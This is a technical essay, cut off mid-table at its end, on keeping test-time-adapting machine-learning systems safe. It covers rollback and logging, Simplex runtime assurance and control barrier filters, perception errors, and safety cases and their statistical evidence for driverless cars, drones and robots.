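A rollback may restore a model that performed poorly under the shift. Adaptation lowered ST-P3's collision rate in heavy fog, so a mistaken rollback there would bring back the higher rate.

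Harm can occur before a monitor detects a failure. The label-free monitor described earlier could need more than a minute of camera images to confirm even a severe failure. P²-TTA's acceptance test responds within a frame, but only to errors in the car's own past motion.

An incomplete rollback can bring the fault back. If the software restored P²-TTA's weights but not its moving average, it would clip the next candidate to within 0.005 of the bad average, leaving the acceptance test as the only protection.

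Repeated switching can destabilise a machine even when each model is stable by itself. Let x be a car's distance from the lane centre and y its heading error, in suitable units. In an artificial example, controller A changes (x, y) to (2y, 0) at each step, and controller B changes it to (0, 2x). From (1, 1), A gives (2, 0) and then (0, 0). B gives (0, 2) and then (0, 0). Either controller removes the error within two steps. Alternating between them gives

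(1, 1) → (2, 0) → (0, 4) → (8, 0) → (0, 16),

and the error doubles every time.

A minimum period between switches would fix this example, since two consecutive steps with either controller bring the error to zero. Separate thresholds for starting and stopping adaptation also help, because they keep a signal that hovers around one value from causing constant switching. For a real vehicle, engineers would have to work out the minimum period from its dynamics.

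An adapting machine therefore needs a safe fallback that does not depend on finding a good set of weights. A car might brake gently to a stop in its lane, and a drone might descend and land. The fallback has to start while the machine still has enough control to complete it. Braking from 100 km/h at 3 metres per second squared takes about nine seconds and 130 metres, and the car still has to steer and detect obstacles throughout. If it uses the adapted perception model to do this, the fault that triggered the fallback will also affect the stop.

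### Recording which model was acting

After a crash involving a frozen model, investigators can load the released version and replay the sensor data. With an adapting model, the version number on the vehicle identifies only the source model. To reconstruct the one that was acting, the log needs:

- the source model's version and the version of the adaptation software, including its settings;
- the adapted parameters, together with any refreshed normalisation statistics;
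- the moving average and the optimiser's internal state, which affect the next update;
- the trigger's readings and thresholds, and the times when adaptation started, paused and stopped;
- every proposed update, its size before and after clipping, its test results and the decision to accept or reject it;
- every checkpoint, reset and rollback, with its cause;
- the sensor data and the model's remembered context from earlier frames;
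- the parameter version behind each planned path, and any switch to the fallback.

A car may still be following a path computed with one set of parameters when the next set is already in memory, so using a timestamp alone to determine which version of the model produced the path can identify the wrong one.

Storage is manageable when few parameters change. P²-TTA adapts 30,208 parameters in UniAD, which take up about 0.12 megabytes at four bytes each. The moving average and Adam's two running averages bring the total to 0.48 megabytes. Saving all of it ten times a second would produce about 17 gigabytes an hour, or less if the software stored only the accepted changes. A method that updates every weight would need far more space. Its developers could instead save only the sensor data and repeat the updates afterwards, but graphics processors can round the same calculation differently from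 one run to the next. Over thousands of updates, those differences could produce a slightly different model from the one that was driving, so the log should also include regular full copies of the weights.

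## Can a fixed safety layer contain a component that learns?

Acceptance tests and rollback are meant to keep bad weights out of an adapting model. Engineers can also assume that some will get through, and place a simpler component, which does not learn, between the model and the machine's brakes or motors. This component checks each command and replaces any that would leave the machine unable to avoid an accident.

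A flight in May 2016 shows why a fixed safety layer is attractive. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce runtime assurance, in which a trusted mechanism filters the commands of a controller that nobody has fully verified. The F-16's mechanism needed only the aircraft's motion, the terrain and a recovery manoeuvre that worked, so it did not have to predict what the pilot would do.

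The same reasoning applies to a neural network. If a simple, verified component can always override the learner, engineers don't have to certify the learner to the same level. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. With a sound override, they don't have to test every set of weights that adaptation might produce, which would be impossible.

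### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha illustrates it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a small verified program prevents it from altering the items and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

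A car cannot try a command, check the result and start again, so Sha's Simplex architecture looks ahead. It combines an advanced controller, a simple verified one and a monitor, which apply this switching rule:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes through. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

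The monitor only has to check whether the machine could recover from a command, not whether the command is a good one. The details of this check depend on the machine, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design a new one for each use.

Simplex suits changing software because it was designed for that purpose. Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented it in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998) as a way to introduce new controllers while a system was running, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. Each adaptation step is, in effect, a small upgrade. In the traditional version, the simple backup controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues added a way to hand control back to a neural controller, and to retrain it online after it proposes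 an unsafe action, in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller.

Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt or delay the simple component. On-board adaptation makes both conditions harder to meet. One of the attempts described earlier to run Tent on a small robot computer forced the whole board to restart. A safety layer on that board would have shut down along with the model, so it needs its own processor, memory and power.

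### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation has turned the idea into an industry standard. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was written mainly for drones. It describes an unverified function surrounded by four verified parts. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor watches for misbehaviour, a recovery function provides a safe alternative, and a switch selects which output reaches the aircraft.

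The standard distinguishes between the bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside them. The gap between the two has to leave enough time to detect the problem, switch and complete the recovery. It also limits where the arrangement counts as protection. If D_M is the set of conditions in which some monitor reliably detects misbehaviour, and D_R the set in which some recovery function reliably works, the system is covered only in their overlap:

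D = D_M ∩ D_R.

Suppose engineers have verified a car's monitor in clear weather and its emergency stop on dry and wet roads. They can then rely on the two to protect the car on wet roads in clear weather, but not in fog. This weakens the case for runtime assurance where adaptation is most useful. An adapting model may learn to drive in conditions its developers never tested, but they can rely on the fixed layer there only if they have tested it in those conditions.

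The approach also moves the burden of certification to the safety components. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, write in *ASTM F3269* that these components need the same assurance level that the unverified function would otherwise have required. ASTM advises designers not to use the method to make up for a poorly designed function. The method does let developers upgrade the unverified function after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

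One example in the standard, an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, comes close to test-time adaptation. A recovery function takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot can also disengage the autopilot or take the controls. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat would have no equivalent to the pilot.

### A margin that may shrink only gradually

Simplex switches between controllers, which can make the machine's behaviour change abruptly. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. It is a formula, h(x), for the safety margin in state x, positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

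h′ ≥ −αh,

where h′ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. A large margin may shrink quickly and a small one only slowly. If the condition always holds, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative. In the version that Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) set out in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, the software chooses the permitted command closest to the one the main controller proposed.

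The margin has to account for how the machine moves. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, as Hobbs and colleagues observe, but it can no longer stop in time. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by b, a suitable margin is

h = gap − v²/(2b).

At 20 m/s, with braking of 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 400/12 = 33.3 m, so the margin is the gap minus 33.3 m. If the car's acceleration is u, the margin changes at the rate h′ = −v(1 + u/b), and the filter's condition becomes

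u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α = 0.5 per second and a gap of 73.3 m, the margin is 40 m and the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 53.3 m it has to brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 33.3 m it has to brake fully. The learned controller can propose any command, including full acceleration, without making the car hit the obstacle.

Now suppose that the perception model overstates the gap by 10 m, reporting 40 m when the obstacle is 30 m away. The filter's calculations are all correct, but they use the wrong distance, so they give a margin of 6.7 m when the real margin is −3.3 m. The filter treats the state as safe and requires braking of only 5 m/s², although even full braking would end in a collision at about 23 km/h. If the error stays at 10 m and the car brakes no harder than the filter requires, it hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h.

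### When the learner supplies the measurements

Whether a fixed filter can contain a learning component therefore depends on which part of the machine is learning. If the controller learns while separate, trusted sensors measure the gap and the speed, the filter contains it under assumptions that engineers can state. In the braking example, the measurements must be accurate, the brakes must deliver 6 m/s², the obstacle must not move towards the car, and the filter must run on time. Even then, the filter prevents only the accident that h describes, so it would not stop the controller from braking hard for no reason with a lorry behind it.

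A safety filter cannot contain a perception model that learns if the filter relies on that model for the distance to an obstacle. A bad update can corrupt both the proposed command and the check on it. P²-TTA adjusts a driving model's perception, so a filter that relied on that model's detections would give little protection against a harmful update. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends Simplex as a way to separate a model's capability from its authority over the machine, but identifies the same gap. If a pedestrian is missing from the system's description of the scene, later reasoning can be formally correct and still fail to account for the pedestrian.

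Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, measured this failure with a frozen perception network. A simulated Go2 robot estimated the distance and direction of an obstacle from camera images, while its controller was set to steer towards the obstacle. With a standard barrier filter, the robot collided in 2% of trials in familiar conditions and in 97% of trials in simulated fog with a cube in place of the familiar sphere.

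A known limit on the perception error would solve the problem. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a buffer for the largest possible error. If the reported gap is never more than 10 m too long, the car can require a reported gap of 43.3 m instead of 33.3 m. But a limit measured on the source model may not hold after an update.

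Yun and Azizan make the buffer proportional to the network's uncertainty. They find the largest ratio of error to uncertainty in labelled data and multiply it by the network's uncertainty about each new image. If the largest ratio came from an error of 2 m at an uncertainty of 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.5 produces a buffer of 10 m. This method reduced the Go2's collision rate in fog from 97% to zero.

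The method also eliminated collisions in simulations of a small car with a laser scanner, where the standard filter had collided in 18% of trials with unfamiliar obstacles. But with one measure of uncertainty, the car got stuck in 66% of trials. With another, it got stuck in 4%, but the calculated margin contained the true distance 21% of the time. The error was probably larger than the buffer for most of that test, so the lack of collisions is encouraging evidence about those simulations, not a guarantee. Adaptation would make such a buffer even less reliable, because the ratio comes from the source model and an update that raises confidence could shrink the buffer while the errors grow.

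### Independent sensing and its cost

The obvious reply is to give the filter its own sensor and an algorithm that does not learn. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, did this with a classical method for finding obstacles in LiDAR data, which are distances measured by laser. They derived strict limits on what the method can detect. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be found if

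y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b here depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, the method would find a 0.7 m obstacle from 50 m away, which allows a speed of about 88 km/h with the same brakes and no reaction time. A 0.4 m obstacle would appear only at 20 m, which allows about 56 km/h. The guarantee therefore comes with a speed limit, set by the smallest object the car must not hit.

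*Perception Simplex* (2022) builds a safety layer on this detector. When the learned perception misses an obstacle and the car is at risk of a collision, the layer abandons the journey and stops the car. It checks only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. It also brakes for anything in its field of view, so a parked van in the next lane can stop the car, endangering the traffic behind.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the safety layer in *Synergistic Simplex* use one learned output, lane positions, to reduce needless braking. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither feeds into the other. They also prove that the safety layer must not use anything that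 feeds into the obstacle detector, because one fault could then defeat both.

The price is a higher risk when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes an accident directly, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The risk of an accident is then

- f₁ with a fully separate safety layer;
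- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ if the layer uses the learned lanes;
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer.

With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.4, these come to 10%, 28% and 55%. The guarantee doesn't cover joint failures, which may be reasonable for a frozen model if they are rare, but adaptation could make them common. The analysis can treat two outputs as independent even when they share a network's early layers, and an update to those layers changes both outputs at once.

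The design also assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away and that no sensor fails. Fog scatters laser light too, so the weather that makes adaptation necessary may also weaken the independent check. In the simulations, LiDAR data arrived twice a second. A car at 20 m/s travels 10 m between scans, which equals the perception error in the braking example.

### Learning how the machine moves

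A fixed filter also depends on a fixed model of the machine's dynamics, and that model can go out of date. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, warn that a physical failure can change a system so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. If a wet road cuts the car's braking from 6 to 4 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 m, but a filter that still assumes 6 m/s² allows only 33.3 m, which is 16.7 m too short.

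Engineers can design for the worst case by using safe sets that hold under every disturbance the model allows, as Hobbs and colleagues describe, but this can be very cautious. A car that always assumed braking of 3 m/s² would need a gap of 66.7 m. Safe-learning methods start with a cautious range of models and narrow it as measurements arrive, while requiring safety for every model still in the range. If recent braking showed that the car could brake at between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s², the filter would use 4.5 and require a gap of 44.4 m. The guarantee still holds as long as the true value stays inside the range.

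That condition is hard to meet. Gentle braking reveals little about the maximum deceleration the tyres can provide, and braking hard enough to measure it is risky. Researchers in adaptive control encountered this conflict between probing and caution decades ago. The road can also change. At a gap of 50 m, the learned model gives a margin of 5.6 m. If the next stretch is icy and the limit falls to 3 m/s², the margin becomes −16.7 m before the car has done anything. The range therefore has to cover the road ahead as well as the road already measured. A cautious designer could let the filter lower its estimate of braking strength immediately, but never raise it above the value found in testing.

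Neural-Fly, the drone controller described earlier, learns dynamics on real hardware and has a proof of stability. In strong wind, it kept a quadrotor within an average of 8.7 cm of its path. The proof doesn't cover distance from obstacles, and an average error doesn't show how large the error can get. If engineers could establish an upper limit on the error, a planner could keep the drone at least that far from walls. Kannan, a contributor to the ASTM standard, used a more conventional safeguard, with a human safety pilot as the recovery function for an experimental aircraft. Over two decades, the aircraft flew with a neural network that learned how its real dynamics differed from the design model.

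### When the safety component adapts too

Some designs let the safety component learn. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, a vision-language model called the Safety Inspector reviews each plan before a robot arm carries it out. For example, if scissors lie near a roll of tape that the robot has to move, a safe plan moves the scissors first. When the Inspector rejects a plan, it lists the safety rules that apply and proposes a correction. The planner tries again, and after three rejections the robot asks a person for help.

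The corrections become training data. A separate reviewer passes or rejects each one, and those that pass update a small set of the Inspector's weights, the model that selects safety rules, and the list of rules itself. The reviewer is GPT-5.5 with a special prompt, and the same model also describes the scenes and writes the plans.

This validation shows that another model found a proposed correction acceptable. It can filter out some obvious mistakes, but it is not independent of the planner. If GPT-5.5 misses a hazard when planning, it may also miss it when reviewing. Corrections are also proposed only when the Inspector rejects a plan. If the Inspector wrongly passes a plan, there is no correction to review and the robot carries out the plan.

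Approving the training examples does not validate the updated Inspector, because a model can learn from correct examples about scissors and get worse at noticing spilled water. In a separate test on 390 cases, adapted Inspectors gave the right verdict 90.0% to 97.7% of the time, depending on the underlying model. The published figures do not show how many errors were unsafe plans the Inspector approved and how many were safe plans it rejected, although only approving unsafe plans put anyone at risk.

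The developers also ran the whole system on 50 scenes in five groups of ten, adapting it after each group. People judged the final plans safe and complete in 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 scenes, respectively. These numbers are too small to show a trend, and the groups differed in difficulty. The developers did not measure the Inspector separately at each stage or compare it with a frozen version. They acknowledge that they have not tested long-term stability and that the system does not replace low-level collision avoidance.

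A safer arrangement would keep the original Inspector frozen alongside the adapted one and let the robot act only on plans that both accept. Updates could then lead to new rejections but could not override the original's. The robot would request help more often because the original's mistaken rejections would remain, and it would still miss hazards that neither version detected. Developers could measure those misses by testing each updated Inspector on a stored set of plans that people had labelled unsafe.

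## How can a safety case cover a component that keeps learning?

Even with a fixed safety layer, an operator needs a safety case, a structured argument that the whole machine is safe enough to use. Adaptation makes this argument difficult to support because some of the evidence comes from tests of weights that the machine may no longer be using.

### The parts of a safety case

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. In one of its examples, a car has to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. Engineers turn this into requirements they can measure in an image, such as that a detected box be no more than 10% larger than the smallest box that fits the pedestrian.

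A very small safety case for such a detector might look like this, with invented figures:

- Claim: at speeds up to 50 km/h, the car detects pedestrians at crossings early enough to stop.
- Argument: the detector finds pedestrians from 50 metres away, and the car needs less than 50 metres to stop.
- Evidence: the detector missed no pedestrians in a test on 3,000 labelled scenes, and the car stopped within 30 metres in a braking test, including its reaction time.
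- Assumptions: the air is clear, the road is dry, the camera is clean, and the car is running the weights that the engineers tested.

Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches. Real cases need a lot of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the safety case for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system. It follows the AMLAS method, which produces 34 items of evidence.

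### What a change of weights invalidates

Suppose the detector adapts to fog on the way to a crossing. The braking test still counts because it did not involve the detector, but the detector test no longer applies directly because its 3,000 scenes were used to test the weights from before the adaptation. Any alarm threshold set from the source model's confidence scores is also in doubt. The adapted detector may be just as good, but the safety case no longer contains evidence of that.

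*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) reports that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, counts an argument as valid only if evidence supports every claim and the evidence itself is valid. Even a well-conducted test can therefore stop supporting a claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists online adaptation, along with new firmware, a recalibrated sensor or a different payload, among the changes that can invalidate a robot's deployment claim with no obvious failure. It recommends tracing each change to the claims and tests it affects, so that a small change doesn't require complete recertification.

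Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, built a prototype that does part of this tracing for a driverless factory vehicle. They attach tags such as "braking distance" to each piece of evidence and write the evidence as formulas or measurements where they can. If the vehicle moves to a factory where it must drive faster, a search for the tag finds the affected evidence, and the software can recalculate the formula and mark it as false.

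One of their formulas would still hold if the weights changed, because it applies to any network that produces a false detection. According to the formula, a vehicle following at a safe distance will not hit the factory vehicle when a false detection makes the factory vehicle stop. But the accuracy measurements all depend on the weights, so every update from on-board adaptation would put them all in doubt.

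Cheng and colleagues distinguish changes that leave all the evidence valid, changes that need new data or tests, and changes that force people to rebuild the argument. A weight update normally needs new tests, but a car that updates its model on every frame has no time to run them.

Much of the existing guidance assumes that learning stops before release. AMLAS, developed by a group at York, focuses mainly on offline supervised learning. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues in the same group, explains that under current practice a retrained network would need a full assessment and a new safety case, because even small changes in the training data can have unpredictable effects. The paper proposes reassessing only the affected parts of the case, but it considers only offline retraining. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*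 (2021) includes a branch for changes to machine-learning components and treats extra verification as almost certainly necessary.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components, including measures during operation, and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and validation of automated driving systems. A developer who follows both still has to supply evidence about the weights that adaptation will produce later.

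### How many miles a claim needs

Road evidence about rare accidents takes a long time to collect. If failures occur independently at a rate of p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, this chance has to be no more than 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20/p ≈ 3/p.

By the same rule, if the detector misses nothing in 3,000 independent test scenes, its miss rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

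A common benchmark for deaths is 1.09 per 100 million miles, close to the American rate in the early 2010s. Showing that a car's rate is below this takes about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

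If the claim is about one set of weights, none of this evidence applies after an update. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a day and receives new weights every 30 days. Each version then drives 30 million miles. Even with no deaths, that shows only that the death rate is below 10 per 100 million miles, a limit about nine times the benchmark. A car that updates its weights ten times a second at 60 mph drives less than three metres with each set.

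Some of the evidence could carry over if engineers could limit how much each update raises the accident rate. If the limit were 1%, the miles driven before an update would still support a bound on the accident rate, only 1% higher. But the permitted increases compound, so after 100 updates the bound would be 2.7 times the original. A 1% limit would also be very hard to establish, because a test on 3,000 scenes would not detect such a small difference.

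Alternatively, the claim can be about the source model and the update rule together. Miles driven by adapting cars then count as evidence about the whole procedure, as long as the procedure stays the same and future conditions resemble those in the test. Even so, the test may include too little driving in fog. If 1% of the 275 million miles were foggy, those 2.75 million miles, with no deaths, would only support a claim that the death rate in fog is below 109 per 100 million miles, which is 100 times the benchmark.

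Continued learning can also serve as evidence in a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which concerns advanced AI systems, not vehicles, uses online training to support the claim that a system's error rate will stay low after release. The paper acknowledges that this claim fails where even a few errors can cause great harm, as they can in driving. Test-time adaptation also has no labels to show that an update has reduced errors.

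### Freezing the model and retraining it centrally

The simplest answer is to avoid on-board learning and retrain the model centrally. Test results and road miles from the whole fleet then apply to the same model. This approach works best when conditions change slowly and labels arrive quickly.

Its main weakness is delay. If a fix takes 30 days and 4,000 cars each drive 200 miles a day, the fleet covers 24 million miles with the old model. The operator can reduce that exposure by keeping the cars off the affected roads, though this reduces the service it can offer.

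When all vehicles run identical weights, a fault in those weights also affects the whole fleet, as in Waymo's recall of nearly 4,000 robotaxis. A central update may not remove the fault, as the Tesla investigation suggests.

A frozen model's safety case can also become invalid. Picardi and colleagues describe a classifier that is 87% accurate, which is acceptable because the car meets the object it must classify only once in ten hours. That implies a misclassification about every 77 hours. If the object becomes twice as common, the interval falls to about 38 hours, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Picardi and colleagues therefore derive monitors, such as a count of how often each class appears, from the assumptions in the safety case.

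### Approving a range of changes in advance

Engineers can also define what may change, show that every permitted version is safe, and let the machine adapt within those limits. The safety case then covers them all, so an update within the limits needs no new argument. This works best for a controller with a few adjustable numbers whose effects are well understood, such as the one-gain aircraft example or Neural-Fly. Whether a regulator may approve changes in advance is a separate legal question.

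Limits on a deep network's weights do not translate into known limits on its behaviour, so it is hard to support a claim that every permitted version is safe. Engineers could instead require each new version to pass a set of tests before it takes control. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update" and describes a release gate of this kind. A candidate first has to pass a frozen set of ordinary and difficult scenarios. It then runs in shadow mode, where its outputs don't yet have full control of the machine, while engineers watch for errors. If monitoring shows that it is getting worse, the operator can stop the learning, restore a checkpoint, narrow the operating conditions or call for human review.

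A gate like this suits a vehicle that adapts overnight in the depot better than one that adapts on every frame. The gate tests only stored scenarios, so the safety case has to include an argument that these represent the conditions the vehicle will meet next.

In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) tested a gated design for the US Navy, which wants to track aircraft on ship decks. Each small image classifier had a reserved set of weights and an active set that continued to learn. The active weights could replace the reserved ones only if they met the safety and performance standards and the reserved weights either failed those standards or were worse. A setting determined whether a person also had to approve the replacement. A monitor checked for forgetting with a stored test set.

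The experiment used images of handwritten digits instead of ships. The classifiers trained on digits rotated by up to 20 degrees, then received digits at steadily larger angles. Retraining with fast replacement kept the system accurate well beyond its original range when the angle changed slowly, but retraining made no significant difference when the angle changed quickly. The published rates overlap, at 10 degrees a step in the fast test and 5 to 20 in the slow one, so it is unclear how fast the angle can change before the method stops working.

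The results show that a gate can allow useful learning, at least on a simple task. They are weak evidence for a safety case because each test ran only three times. The design also included a component to predict future failures and another to certify the system for a certain period, but Goodman and colleagues left testing both to future work.

### Resting the argument on a fixed safety layer

If a verified layer stops the car whenever a collision is near, the safety case's main claim depends much less on the accuracy of the learned model, so most of the argument still holds when the model's weights change. This approach works best when the layer has its own sensors and engineers have tested it in the same conditions in which the model adapts. The main weakness arises when the layer takes its measurements from the adapting model.

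Even an independent layer does not make the learner irrelevant, because no layer works every time. If the two fail independently,

accidents per mile = dangerous commands per mile × chance that the layer fails.

Suppose the learned model gives one dangerous command every 10,000 miles and the layer fails to stop one in 10,000 of those commands. Accidents then happen once per 100 million miles. If a bad update makes dangerous commands 100 times more frequent, accidents happen once per million miles, even though the layer is unchanged.

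The safety case therefore needs a limit on how often the learner may issue a dangerous command that has to be overridden. Engineers can check this limit fairly quickly, because by the 3/p rule, 30,000 miles without such a command are enough to show a rate below one per 10,000 miles. A fleet could drive that far again after each central update or new version of the adaptation procedure, but no single car could do so with weights that last a fraction of a second.

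### Reassessing the case as evidence arrives

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes that engineers connect the safety argument to data from the system in operation, so that new evidence can change their confidence in a claim or trigger a change to the argument. Ewen Denney, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, objects to the idea that with a safety case "you get it approved and then forget about it" (quoted in NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases*, 2020).

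Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* describes a cycle in which engineers identify the uncertain parts of the safety case, monitor them, analyse the data and respond. When traffic gets too dense, one sample rule removes the branches of an argument that assume light traffic. Another creates an urgent task for an engineer when confidence in a claim falls below a threshold.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) point out in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* that online learning can invalidate an accepted safety case. They recommend changing the written argument between missions, because it exists mainly to convince people. During a mission, the machine needs a number it can act on, which software can provide by reassessing confidence while the machine is moving.

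Their example was a simulated unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network with more than two million parameters estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline. A separate probabilistic model combined these estimates with the camera image and a check for unusual images. It then calculated the probability that the aircraft was really within 2 metres of the line, at that moment and over the next two seconds. If the probability of being outside that range reached 30%, the claim no longer held. The software turned the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

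In one overcast test, the network's own estimates revealed only 1% of the cases where the aircraft was too far from the line. The probabilistic model detected 99% of them, but also wrongly rejected 20% of the cases where the aircraft was close enough. This is good evidence that a separate model can detect a failure that does not show in the network's output.

However, the network was frozen. Asaadi and colleagues built the probabilistic model from about 37,000 images, using the aircraft's true position and the network's estimates, so the model could become inaccurate if the network adapted. A dynamic safety case for an adapting network must also reassess its monitors.

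### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 defines a safety performance indicator (SPI) as a metric, backed by evidence, that compares a measured value with a threshold to check a claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, that claim has failed. A performance measure such as average speed or punctuality is an SPI only if it bears on a safety claim. Herd and Heinemann distinguish lagging indicators, which count outcomes such as accidents, from leading indicators, which measure earlier signs such as low-confidence classifications.

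Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, give the example of no more than one sideways runway excursion in a million taxi operations. A count of excursions is meaningless without the number of operations. Even so, this is a weak test, because a system with a true rate of three excursions per million operations would still have a 20% chance of passing.

Denney and Pai want such indicators to reveal practical drift, in which a system slowly moves away from the level of risk that its approvers accepted. For example, an airport might loosen its limits on taxiing aircraft to save time. Nothing goes wrong at first, so the looser limits seem safe, but the margin for error has shrunk. An adapting model could shrink a margin in the same way without anyone deciding to relax a limit.

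Herd and Heinemann use an SPI to update confidence in a detector of traffic cones. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. During simulated driving, a frame violates the SPI if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The software divides each window of ten frames into

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2),

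where r is the number of good frames and s the number of violations. With seven good frames and three violations, belief is 0.58, disbelief 0.25 and uncertainty 0.17. Good windows raise confidence in the claim gradually, while violations lower it at once.

This asymmetry is sensible for safety, but the simulator supplied the true number of cones, which is unavailable to a car on the road. The car could count the cones it missed from further away but detected up close, though this count would omit cones it never detected. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, which is false when a car drives past one long construction site.

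Updates create a further difficulty for methods that combine old and new evidence. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, start with a count of m events in N missions. If the next k missions bring more events than expected, they revise the estimated probability by adding the new counts to the old. For example, 10 failures in 10,000 missions followed by 6 in the next 2,000 give

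(10 + 6)/(10,000 + 2,000) = 0.13%.

If the weights changed after the first 10,000 missions, the failure rate since the update is 6/2,000, or 0.3%. The combined rate is less than half of that because most of the missions used the earlier weights. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing uncertainty as evidence gets older. For an adapting model, it would make sense to increase uncertainty after each update too, and to keep separate records for each version where there is enough data.

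Denney and colleagues also specify how to respond when the estimated accident risk increases. If the risk stays below the target, the operator can improve a weak safeguard or accept the risk. If it exceeds the target, operation should stop.

Continuous reassessment works best when informative events are frequent and someone can establish what happened. Its main weakness is that the evidence arrives after people have been exposed to the risk. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors often report only whether the system has broken a limit, without calculating how likely a failure is, and that their detection of rain or darkness may be uncertain. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that a continuous flow of data can overwhelm the people and tools that maintain the safety argument.

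To limit how much must be rechecked after an update, a recent proposal by Zheng and colleagues recommends recording which assumptions each piece of evidence depends on. An update that keeps a component's agreed inputs, outputs and error limits might then need only local checks, while one that changes them could invalidate several other claims. The proposal does not specify how to decide when old evidence is still valid.

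There is little practical experience to show how well this works. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) found few practical applications of dynamic safety cases and developed patterns for robots that work beside people. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of machine learning in operation, including runtime assurance and audit records. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic production settings.

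### A safety argument for a detector that adapts to fog

Suppose the pedestrian detector from the earlier example adapts its scale and shift parameters in fog. The main claim is that the car avoids hitting pedestrians at crossings when driving at up to 30 km/h in fog no thicker than a stated limit. The table shows part of a possible argument, again with invented figures.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | After an update |
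|---|---|---|
| The source detector misses fewer than 0.1% of pedestrians in clear air | No misses in 3,000 labelled scenes | Applies only to the source weights |
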